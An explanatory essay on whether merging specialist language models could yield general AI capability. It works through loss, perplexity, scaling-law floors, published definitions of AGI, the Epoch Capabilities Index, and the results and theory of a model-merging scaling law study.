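# Whether combining domain specialist models yields general AI capability, and what scaling laws for loss establish

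## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by averaging or adding their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In work on language models, the networks are usually specialists, meaning copies of one general model that have each been trained further in a single field such as biology or code. The merged model is no larger than any one of them, and making it requires no retraining. Merging appeals to people who cannot afford to train one model on everything, and to people who may share a model but not the private data it was trained on. It has also raised the hope that specialists might be combined into a system with general ability.

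*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from more than ten thousand merged models. The average prediction error falls along a simple curve as more specialists are merged, steeply at first and then more slowly. The abstract of the first version, which appeared in September 2025, ended by saying that composing specialists brings predictable gains, "offering a complementary path toward AGI-level systems". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, very roughly means an AI system that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. The abstract didn't define the term, and neither the main text nor the conclusion returned to the phrase.

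The version in the 2026 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) does not contain that sentence. Its abstract ends with a narrower claim, that merging is a predictable, budget-aware alternative to multitask fine-tuning (training one model on the data from all the domains together). The conference's web listing for *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* still has the older abstract, including the AGI sentence, followed by a plain-language summary that does not mention AGI.

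The inference is worth testing regardless of who now holds it. Wang and colleagues measured prediction error, but the sentence was about general intelligence. It also referred to composing specialists, and merging is only one way to do that.

### Models and the ways of combining them

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Pretraining is this process applied to a broad corpus, and a model with no other training is a base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large corpus. He argues that the many other techniques in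 modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

All later training is post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), credits the reinforcement-learning stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

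A specialist is a model trained further, or separately, on one domain. Wang and colleagues made nine specialists from each base model by further training, covering five fields of mathematics, three sciences and code. A generalist is one model meant to work across all domains. Researchers often call specialists "experts", which can be confused with a different use of the word below.

Specialists can be combined in several ways. Merging combines their weights into one model the size of a single specialist. An ensemble runs the specialists side by side and averages their predictions or takes a vote. A router passes each input to the specialist best suited to it. A mixture of experts builds a similar mechanism into a single network, whose layers contain many sub-networks ("experts"), and a learned router selects a few of them for each token. Distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs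 of one or more others. Finally, the specialists can stay separate systems that exchange messages and divide up a job. The curve that Wang and colleagues fitted describes merging, and whether a similar curve holds for the other methods would need separate testing.

### Loss and perplexity

The prediction error in question is cross-entropy loss, or loss for short. To compute it, take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average over the text:

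L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities. Suppose a text has two tokens to predict, and the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The negative logarithms are 0.693 and 1.386, and their average, the loss, is 1.040. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 2.83. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Pachocki treats loss and perplexity as equivalent measures because each can be calculated from the other. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

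The same logarithm links loss to compression. With base 2 in place of the natural logarithm, the two predictions have losses of 1 bit and 2 bits. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that this loss is the least number of bits needed to store the token so that anyone with the same model can recover it exactly. A better predictor can therefore store the same text in less space.

Loss rises sharply when a model gives a correct token a very low probability. A second model that gave the two correct tokens probabilities of 0.74 and 0.01 would have the same average probability as the first, 0.375, but its loss would be 2.45 and its perplexity 11.6. Nearly all of that loss would come from the second token.

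Comparing losses between models takes care because loss is averaged per token, and models can split text into tokens differently. Suppose another model's tokenizer, the component that splits the text, treats both pieces in the two-token example as a single token. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.125 (0.5 × 0.25), it predicts the text exactly as well as the first model, but its loss is 2.079 and its perplexity is 8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives differences in tokenizers, data and training as one of two obvious problems with using perplexity as a measure. The other is that it leaves out post-training.

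The choice of text matters just as much. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models. Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI scored all of them on one fixed dataset drawn from its own codebase. The dataset was "held out", meaning that OpenAI kept it out of the training data so that a model could not score well by memorising it. Using the same held-out dataset makes the 13 figures far easier to compare, though Mowshowitz reports a worry that they may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The figures are also a poor guide to how well the models predict other kinds of text, such as medical notes.

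OpenAI's record and the figures for merging also measure different losses. OpenAI's record is of pretraining loss, which, as Kaplan points out, does not depend on later reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues merged specialist models that had already been through further training, then measured the merged models' loss on held-out text from the specialists' domains. Both are cross-entropy losses, but a trend in one does not necessarily hold for the other.

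### Scaling laws and floors

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that gives loss as a function of something one can increase: model size, data, computing power or the number of specialists. The common form is a power law plus a constant:

L(x) = E + A × x^(−α)

The variable x is the quantity being increased. E is the floor, which the curve approaches but does not cross. The remaining term is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as x grows. With the invented values E = 1.5, A = 1 and α = 0.5, the curve runs as follows.

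| x | Reducible loss | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.500 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 2.000 | 7.4 |
| 16 | 0.250 | 1.750 | 5.8 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 1.625 | 5.1 |
| 256 | 0.063 | 1.563 | 4.8 |

Every fourfold increase in x halves the reducible loss. This regularity makes the law useful for planning, since a few cheap measurements at small x predict the results of expensive ones at large x. It also means that each added unit of x lowers the loss by less. Adding three units, from 1 to 4, lowers the loss by 0.5, while adding 192 units, from 64 to 256, lowers it by about 0.06. Perplexity stays above 4.48, the exponential of 1.5, however large x becomes.

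Part of any floor comes from the text, because no model can predict with certainty whether a writer will choose "big" or "large". But a fitted floor can be well above that limit, because it is the loss approached as one quantity grows while everything else stays fixed. In the merging law, that quantity is the number of specialists, and the floor is lower when the base model is larger. Adding more specialists to a small base would therefore approach a loss that a larger base could get below.

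### From specialists to AGI in four premises

Wang and colleagues did not set out an argument leading from prediction error to AGI. Anyone who wants to get from their measurements to the sentence in the first abstract needs something like these four premises:

1. Adding specialists lowers loss predictably.
2. Lower loss means better performance on tasks.
3. Better performance across domains amounts to general capability.
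4. The trend extends to human level or beyond.

The word "complementary" weakens the conclusion somewhat, because it suggests that merging would contribute alongside larger base models and would not have to reach AGI alone. The argument for even this weaker conclusion needs all four premises, and any one of them can be false while the others are true. If one is false, the argument fails, but the conclusion might still be true for some other reason.

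Whether adding specialists helps may depend on where they come from. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, the specialists shared a base model and a training recipe. Hitit (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, studied merging models of mixed origin that had not been prepared for it. Only Task Arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably produced gains. It adds up the differences between each specialist's weights and the base model's. The more elaborate methods typically brought no notable improvement over the base model. Someone could therefore accept every later step of the argument and still doubt that it applies to existing specialists that were not prepared for merging.

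Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss is an average over all tokens, so a model can lower it by getting better at punctuation, stock phrases or the style of a particular source, with little effect on whether its answers are right. Wang and colleagues also ran their merged models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The scores generally rose with the number of specialists but could level off earlier than the loss did, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the scores follow the same law.

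Performance can also improve with hardly any change in pretraining loss. On Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's record, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a more artificial example. One could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, but it would incur a large penalty at every Z in ordinary text. Neither case contradicts the premise that lower loss brings better performance, because the premise does not imply the converse, but both show that a model's ability cannot be inferred from its loss alone.

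Even if performance rises in every domain, a merged model might answer biology questions and write sound code, yet fail at a job that needs both, or at a kind of task that none of its specialists was trained on. Whether that model has general capability depends on what the term means, so more measurements of loss cannot settle the question.

The step to human level is an extrapolation, and the invented curve above shows how sensitive it can be. If human-level performance corresponded to a loss of 1.6, the curve would reach it at x = 100. If the right value were 1.51, x would have to be 10,000, and if it were 1.45, no x would be enough, because that is below the curve's floor. A difference of a few hundredths can therefore determine whether the target is reachable, even when the floor is known exactly. In practice, people have to estimate the floor from the same measurements as the rest of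 the curve, and they would also need some way to decide which loss, if any, counts as human level. Pachocki acknowledges both difficulties in his case for perplexity as a shared measure. Larsen and colleagues list four challenges from his post, including an unknown floor and the measure's detachment from evaluations that anyone could act on.

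## What general capability requires beyond a set of specialities

General capability can mean coverage (handling many domains), joint use (drawing on several skills within one task), or acquisition (learning new kinds of task). One of these abilities can exist without another. A ten-year-old can practice almost none of the professions but could learn most of them, while a medical reference program might cover every disease and be unable to learn anything.

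### What published definitions require

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like at a task they know in advance, by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. Chollet gives the example of a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited data from any one video game, the table could master that game but would still fail at a different one. A fair measure of intelligence must therefore account for what a system started with, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones.

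Chollet also designed a puzzle benchmark, ARC, to measure this ability. A survey of work on it, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. The comparison uses running costs, which are only a rough stand-in for the knowledge and experience Chollet had in mind.

In the position paper *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) classify AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. A "Competent AGI" would perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They classify AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as superhuman but narrow.

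The framework concerns what a system can do, not how it does it, so it does not rule out a set of specialists. However, the tasks include learning new skills, which Morris and colleagues call essential to generality because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. They expect a general system would have to pass a very high share of the tasks, though probably not all, and they decline to name a figure. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework makes generality all or nothing. They prefer five levels, which would leave room for a combination much broader than one specialist but still far from general.

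*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten broad abilities, each weighted 10%, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of how human cognitive abilities are organised. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. These October 2025 results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but the breakdown by ability shows what subject specialists can and cannot add.

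| Ability | GPT-5's score (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 |
| Visual processing | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 6 |
| Speed | 3 |

GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and for the science questions within general knowledge. Adding specialists in mathematics, science and code, like those Wang and colleagues merged, could not have improved its scores on those tests. Nearly all of the 43 missing points were for abilities that no school subject teaches. A specialist in vision or speech might have recovered some of them. Memory storage is harder because the system must retain what it learns from recent experience, and fixed weights do not change with use. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a module that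 continually adjusts the model's weights might provide it.

They also warn against relying on the total. A system with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90% and still have a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as sufficient ability in every domain, so an extreme weakness in one impairs the whole. The ordinary mean of nine scores of 100% and one of 0% is 90%, but their geometric mean is zero. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead compares a system with a sample of people on each of ten faculties, which keeps the weak ones visible.

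Applied to a combination of specialists, the three definitions set different tests:

| Definition | What would count as success | Senses tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Learning unfamiliar tasks from little experience | Acquisition |
| Morris and colleagues | Matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Coverage and acquisition |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult on all ten abilities | Coverage of basic abilities, some joint use, and acquisition through memory |

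None of these definitions includes, as a separate requirement, that a system use its specialities together. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest, since many of their tests need two or more abilities at once. Understanding a film, for example, takes sight, hearing and working memory. Their standard is also a single educated person, and they explicitly exclude the pooled expertise of everyone. A combination of specialist models could therefore know far more than their definition requires and still fail to meet it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this kind of definition does not specify whether performance under prompting is enough. That would matter if a person had to tell the combination which specialist to use.

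### A thousand flawless specialists

An AI system could combine 1,000 models, each flawless in one speciality and useless outside it, with a switch that sends every question to the right model. It would get full marks on any exam whose questions each belong to one of the 1,000 fields.

A system that sends each request to one of 1,000 specialist models cannot plan a clinical trial that is both statistically sound and legal in Brazil. It can choose the statistics model or the law model, but neither can produce the plan. Developers could train another specialist for each pair of fields, but there are 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2), and 166,167,000 triples if some tasks need three fields. Most of these combinations are useless, since few people need an expert in both Byzantine coinage and neonatal surgery, but if one in a thousand mattered, that would still leave about 500 pairs and 166,000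 triples.

Dividing the task and sending each part to a different specialist would be more sensible, and it works well when the parts are independent. In the clinical trial, the parts affect each other. The law limits who may take part, which changes how many participants the statistician needs, and a new recruitment plan may raise new legal questions. A coordinator has to identify these connections and carry the relevant part of one answer into the next question. This requires a fair amount of knowledge of both fields, so the coordinator would do much more than route questions, and much of the system's generality would lie in it.

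This is an extreme case. Specialists trained from the same base model contain a good deal of knowledge from outside their own fields, and only experiments can show how well a combination of them uses several skills at once.

A domain that nobody trained for causes a different problem. If someone invents a programming language unlike any existing one, the switch has no suitable specialist for questions about it. Developers can restore coverage by training a 1,001st specialist, but they, rather than the system, would have found and filled the gap. Chollet makes the same point about chess programs, whose skill reflects the intelligence of the people who built them.

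Chollet distinguishes situations that are new to a system from those that are also new to its developers, and notes that the two coincide if the developers count as part of the system. A combination of specialists could therefore pass a test of acquiring new skills if it included automated developers that detect a missing speciality, collect the data and train the new specialist. It would still be a poor learner if each new speciality took as much data as the earlier ones.

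Under Morris and colleagues' framework, the original switch would reach superhuman performance on a huge number of tasks but still not be AGI. They propose a benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, and they hold that a system is not AGI if testers find tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. A tester could find such tasks just by combining two fields.

### Firms and universities

Groups of human specialists do achieve general results. No single engineer knows how to build an entire airliner, yet manufacturers build them, and universities regularly open departments in fields that did not exist a generation earlier. Chollet accepts that companies, markets and science as an institution fit common definitions of intelligence, and suggests people do not call them intelligent because they are not human-like enough. If such organisations count as generally capable, being a combination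 of specialists does not by itself disqualify a system.

The members of these organisations, though, share a language and a large stock of everyday knowledge, and all of them can learn. An accountant can read an engineer's memo about a delay, realise that a payment will now fall in the next tax year, ask about it, and learn enough engineering to follow the answer. Nobody has to foresee that the two specialities will overlap. When a new field appears, people from neighbouring fields learn it. Human specialists are generalists with extra training, and a firm depends on their general abilities whenever work doesn't fit the roles it has defined.

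Amazon Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace that does little more than distribute small tasks to human workers. Morris and colleagues list it as "General Non-AI". It is general because the workers are people. If a flawless single-purpose program replaced each worker, the marketplace would become the system of 1,000 specialists and have the same trouble with mixed and unfamiliar tasks.

Specialist language models lie somewhere between those programs and human employees. Copies of one base model share a language and much common knowledge, so the comparison with a firm fits them better than it fits the imaginary thousand. The comparison is weaker for learning. A model can use information in its input, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe very long inputs as a workaround for missing long-term memory, and say it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Eric Drexler's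 proposal for comprehensive AI services and the later idea of a "patchwork" AGI both rely on cooperation among AI systems to achieve what firms achieve.

### A single score for capability

Researchers often summarise a model's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve:

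score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 should score 27%, 50% and 73%. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them, with a small penalty on extreme values. This lets them compare two models that never took the same test, through other models and tests that link them.

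The scale has no natural zero or unit. Only the difference between C and D enters the formula, so adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a scale that puts the same two models at 130 and 150. GPT-5 is 46% higher on the first scale and 15% higher on the second, and neither percentage measures how much more capable it is.

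Equal intervals are also partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. It is tempting to read each point as the same amount of capability. But suppose one replaces every C with c = e^C and every D with d = e^D. The formula becomes

score = c^α / (c^α + d^α)

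and predicts exactly the same scores. Capabilities of 0, 1 and 2, which are evenly spaced, turn into 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which are not. The benchmark results cannot show which spacing is right, because both versions fit them equally well.

Ho and colleagues found an example of this when they compared their capability scores with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. A steady rise of 0.55 units a year in capability score corresponded to time horizons growing about 7.6-fold a year, so the same progress looks linear on one measure and exponential on the other. The shape of any graph of ECI against loss may likewise depend on the scale used to measure capability.

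Using one number also assumes that models differ along one dimension. Ho and colleagues say this is false and that they adopted it for simplicity. The assumption still works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index accounted for about 81% of the variation on average. The exceptions follow a pattern in which Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. A separate analysis they cite found a second dimension, which its author called "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

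The assumption matters more for specialists. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a model specialised in code, and Yi-34B, a general model of about the same size, came out on the same day in November 2023. Epoch AI gives the coder an ECI of 96 and the generalist 117, with intervals that do not overlap. This gap does not show that the coder was worse at code, because a specialist's ECI also depends on which tests it was given, and the available tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double that benchmark's weight in the index.

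The system of 1,000 specialists would score extremely well on this index. If it got everything right on every benchmark, only the penalty on extreme values would keep its estimated capability finite. But the score would not measure whether the system could use its specialities together or acquire new ones unless some of the benchmarks tested those abilities.

### Why correlated scores are not proof of one ability

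The index works as well as it does because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Human intelligence tests show the same pattern, which psychologists summarise as a general factor, *g*. The pattern could come from a single ability that every test draws on, or from many separate abilities that improve together. Developers who spend more on training usually get a model that is better at history, algebra and code, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which various AI capabilities correlate strongly with pretraining compute. Thirty-eight unrelated skills would produce correlated scores if more compute improved them all.

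Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to do well at swimming and sit-ups, so a battery of athletic tests would also yield a general factor. That factor would help predict results in a new sport, but it would not correspond to any one organ or mean that a fit person could cope on the surface of Venus.

Correlations between abilities may also fail to hold outside the population in which they were measured. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it very well must have learned it, and can probably learn other things too. That inference fails for chess programs because they acquired the skill in another way. Similarly, a high score on familiar benchmarks may be fair evidence of other abilities in a model trained on a broad range of text, but it is much weaker evidence of them in a set of specialists assembled to cover those benchmarks.

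## Averaging the weights of specialists: what the merging law shows

Merging turns specialists into one model of the original size, so it needs no switch or coordinator. The curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to merged models is the main evidence for the premise that adding specialists lowers loss predictably. The premise holds within their pool of nine specialists. But in their theory, loss falls because differences between specialists cancel out, which doesn't establish how much of any one specialist's knowledge the merged model keeps.

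### Task vectors and merging methods

A specialist has the same list of weights as its base model, with slightly different values. Subtracting the base's weights from the specialist's gives its task vector, the record of every change that the extra training made. If θ₀ stands for the base's weights and θᵢ for those of specialist i, the task vector is vᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. Equal-weight merging adds the average of k task vectors to the base:

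merged weights = θ₀ + (c/k) × (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_k)

The number c sets how far the merged model moves from the base. Wang and colleagues compared four methods of this kind. A single weight can show how they differ. Suppose it is 1.00 in the base and 1.30, 1.10 and 0.80 in three specialists, so the changes are +0.30, +0.10 and −0.20.

| Method | What it does with the changes | Merged weight |
|---|---|---|
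| Average | Takes their mean (c = 1) | 1.067 |
| Task Arithmetic | Adds them up and scales the sum, here to 0.8 times the mean | 1.053 |
| TIES | Drops the smallest changes in each specialist, then averages only those that agree with the majority direction, weighted by size | 1.200 |
| DARE | Sets randomly chosen changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate, then averages | 1.067 on average |

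The TIES result assumes that none of the three changes is small enough to drop. The two positive changes add up to more than 0.20, so TIES leaves out the −0.20 and averages the other two.

The choice of merging method mattered little for large models. When Wang and colleagues merged eight specialists built on a base with 32 billion parameters (weights), the four methods' losses were within about 2% of each other. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) also found that the methods gave similar results on large models already trained to follow instructions.

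### The experiments and the fitted curve

Wang and colleagues started with seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained nine specialists from each base with identical settings. The training data included 93,700 mathematics problems across five fields, 20,000 problems each in biology, physics and chemistry, and 82,000 coding problems. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote all the solutions.

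For each k from one to nine, they merged every possible set of k specialists and averaged the resulting losses on held-out text. There are 36 possible pairs and 126 sets of five, but only one set of nine. For bases above 8 billion parameters they used a random sample of the sets to save computation. The average loss closely followed this formula:

average loss = L* + B × N^(−β) + A₀ × N^(−γ) / (k + b)

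N is the size of the base model in billions of parameters. The first two terms make up the floor, which falls towards a limit of L* as the base model grows. Merging more specialists reduces the last term. The offset b is usually small and adjusts the curve at low k. When fitted separately to each domain and method, the formula accounted for 97% to more than 99% of the variation in average loss.

In the median case, going from one specialist to five achieved 85% of the loss reduction from going to nine, and going to six achieved 90%. Averaged over the nine domains, going from one specialist to nine lowered the loss from 0.816 to 0.739 on the smallest base and from 0.493 to 0.430 on the 32B base. The difference between the two bases is much larger than the gain from merging on either.

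Some of the 72B figures are extrapolations. For DARE, Wang and colleagues measured an average loss of 0.464 with one 72B specialist and 0.425 with eight. For Average, Task Arithmetic and TIES, they extrapolated from smaller models in the appendix. They forecast that the loss with nine specialists would fall another 6–10% between 32B and 72B, and also forecast how much the results would vary from one set of specialists to another. The DARE measurements show that merging can substitute for some increase in size, since eight merged 32B specialists had a loss of 0.463, almost the same as the average single 72B specialist. Once the specialists are trained, merging them takes very little compute. Averaging nine 72B specialists took 38 minutes of GPU time.

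The biology results for the Average method show how the terms compare. The fitted values are L* = 0.639, B = 0.620, β = 0.372, A₀ = 0.159 and b = 0.023, with γ so close to zero that the gain from merging hardly depends on the size of the base. For a 7B base, the floor is 0.639 + 0.620 × 7^(−0.372), or about 0.939. The formula then gives these losses on biology text:

| Specialists merged | 7B base | 32B base |
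|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.095 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 1.018 | 0.888 |
| 5 | 0.971 | 0.841 |
| 9 | 0.957 | 0.827 |
| Unlimited (the floor) | 0.939 | 0.809 |

Adding unlimited specialists to a merge of nine 7B models would lower the loss by only another 0.018. Starting from a 32B base instead would lower the loss floor by 0.130, about seven times as much. Even with unlimited specialists and a base model of unlimited size, the loss would still be 0.639, according to the fit.

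### Why the loss falls as 1/k

Wang and colleagues derive the shape of the curve from how averages behave. They treat the task vectors as independent draws from one population, with a mean update μ and some spread. An average of k task vectors is then μ plus an error that shrinks as k grows. If the changes to a single weight have variance σ² across specialists, the average of k of them has variance σ²/k.

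The next step turns this variance into loss. Close to the mean update, one can approximate the loss by its slope a and its curvature h. If the merged weight misses the mean by ε, then

loss ≈ loss at the mean + a × ε + ½ × h × ε²

Positive and negative errors are equally common on average, so the slope term averages out to zero. The squared term does not, because ε² is positive in both directions, and its average is c²σ²/k. The result is

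average loss ≈ loss at the mean + ½ × h × c² × σ² / k

A real model has billions of weights, so the variance becomes a covariance matrix Σ and the curvature becomes the Hessian matrix H. The product hσ² becomes Tr(HΣ), which adds up the specialists' disagreements, counting them more in directions where the loss curves steeply. Disagreement about weights that barely affect predictions adds almost nothing to this sum.

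The floor is the loss of the base model after it has moved by c times the mean update. A second-order expansion around the base gives

floor ≈ L(θ₀) + c × g·μ + ½ × c² × μᵀHμ

where g is the slope of the loss at the base. Everything in this expression depends on the base model or the mean update. In the theory, then, even an infinite number of specialists produces one particular model a short distance from the base, and the only way they influence its floor is through their average.

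A plain average of ten specialists' weights keeps only a tenth of a change that one specialist made, but all of a change that all ten made. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, some of the shared changes may have little to do with the domains. All nine specialists learned from solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written, so the average change may include a good deal of DeepSeek-R1's style of setting out an answer. Wang and colleagues did not separate this style from knowledge of biology or algebra.

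The biology curve falls because larger sets of specialists are less extreme mixtures of the same nine task vectors, not because more biological knowledge enters the merged model. A random set of k specialists includes the biology specialist with probability k/9, and the merge then gives that specialist a weight of 1/k, so its average share is k/9 × 1/k = 1/9 for every k. The curve starts high because a single specialist chosen at random is usually one of the eight that had no extra training in biology.

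### Drawing from a pool of nine

The proof assumes independent draws, but the experiment drew sets from a fixed pool without replacement. Once a set includes all nine specialists, there is nothing left to vary. The standard formula for sampling from a finite pool gives the variance of the average as

σ² × (9 − k) / (8k) = σ² × (9/(8k) − 1/8)

This is also a straight line in 1/k. As long as the quadratic approximation holds, the average loss must follow such a line for any nine task vectors, even random noise. A good fit therefore confirms that the approximation works, but it does not test what a new domain would add.

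For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and a loss of 1 + 0.1 × (θ − 4)², and three specialists have weights of 0, 3 and 6. Their average loss is 1.70. The three possible pairs have averaged weights of 1.5, 3 and 4.5 and an average loss of 1.25, and the merge of all three has a loss of 1.10. The curve 0.8 + 0.9/k, where k is the number of specialists merged, fits these results exactly, but its floor is 0.8, and no value of θ can bring the loss below 1. The specialist with a weight of 3 also had a loss of 1.10 on its own, the same as the merge of all three.

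The spread that Wang and colleagues measured fits sampling from a finite pool better than independent draws. If the draws were independent, the variance in loss between different merges should fall about eightfold as k goes from one to eight. With a pool of nine specialists, it should fall about 64-fold. On the smallest base model, the measured variance fell 36-fold for chemistry and 121-fold for algebra. With DARE, which adds random variation of its own, the variance in average loss fell about 23-fold. So part of the growing consistency they report arises because any two sets of eight specialists from a pool of nine share at least seven.

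The same algebra explains the paper's finding that the losses for one, two and four specialists are enough to predict the rest of the curve up to nine. This helps in deciding how many specialists from an existing pool to merge. Predicting the loss beyond nine requires assuming that the next specialists will resemble the ones already in the pool. The 0.018 in the biology example depends entirely on that assumption.

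They also recorded how each domain's loss changed when they added a particular specialist to a merge, which is a better guide to the effect of a new domain. With DARE on the 32B base, adding the physics specialist lowered the loss on biology by 0.074, and adding the biology specialist lowered the loss on chemistry by 0.076. But adding the algebra specialist raised the loss on physics by 0.026. On average, a mathematics specialist raised the loss on the sciences by 0.013, and a science specialist raised the loss on mathematics by 0.005. These increases are small, but the pool consisted mostly of related fields. If the next ten specialists covered unrelated fields such as law, cooking and poetry, there would be little reason to expect the merged model to keep improving at biology.

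Wang and colleagues also tried a pool of 16, adding specialists in Japanese, Korean, medicine, emotion, elementary mathematics, Java and arranging houses. They used Task Arithmetic on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The loss, averaged over all 16 domains, kept falling:

| Specialists merged | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.777 |
| 4 | 0.733 |
| 8 | 0.687 |
| 16 | 0.644 |

They describe this as the same floor-and-tail pattern, but the numbers fit it poorly when b is small. Under a 1/k law, each doubling of k should bring half the gain of the previous one, but here every doubling lowered the loss by about 0.044. A 1/k curve through the first two results has a floor of 0.689, and the merges of eight were already below it. The formula can fit the data only if b is about 4 to 8, whereas in the nine-domain fits it was never much above 1.2. Either the quadratic approximation is less accurate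 for this more varied pool, or the random sets they sampled were unrepresentative.

The gains from merging lasted longer than the law predicts, which is encouraging for merging but counts against the premise that loss falls *predictably*. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of adding new domains to the original nine, because each set drew on all 16 specialists from the start. On code, one of the original domains, the loss was 0.485 with ten or twelve specialists and rose to 0.491 with all 16.

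### Merged models against the matching specialist

A biologist cannot use the law alone to choose between a merged model and a biology specialist, because its starting point, k = 1, averages over all the specialists, most of which were trained on other subjects. Wang and colleagues' benchmark results allow a comparison between merged models and individual specialists. They trained five specialists from Llama 3.1 8B, covering mathematics, code, instruction-following, safety and general language ability, then tested every combination under Task Arithmetic. Their list identifying the specialists does not match the scores, so the table gives the best score any single specialist achieved on each test.

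| Test | Average single specialist | Best single specialist | All five merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.180 | 0.468 | 0.272 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.369 | 0.835 | 0.679 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.251 | 0.545 | 0.251 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 0.296 | 0.543 | 0.421 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 0.481 | 0.558 | 0.569 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.485 | 0.540 | 0.528 |
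| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 0.476 | 0.816 | 0.428 |

The merged model beat the average specialist on most of these tests, so the overall average improved. It beat the best specialist only on MBPP+, and only slightly. Its score was more than 40% lower than the best specialist's on MATH-500 and more than 50% lower on IFEval.

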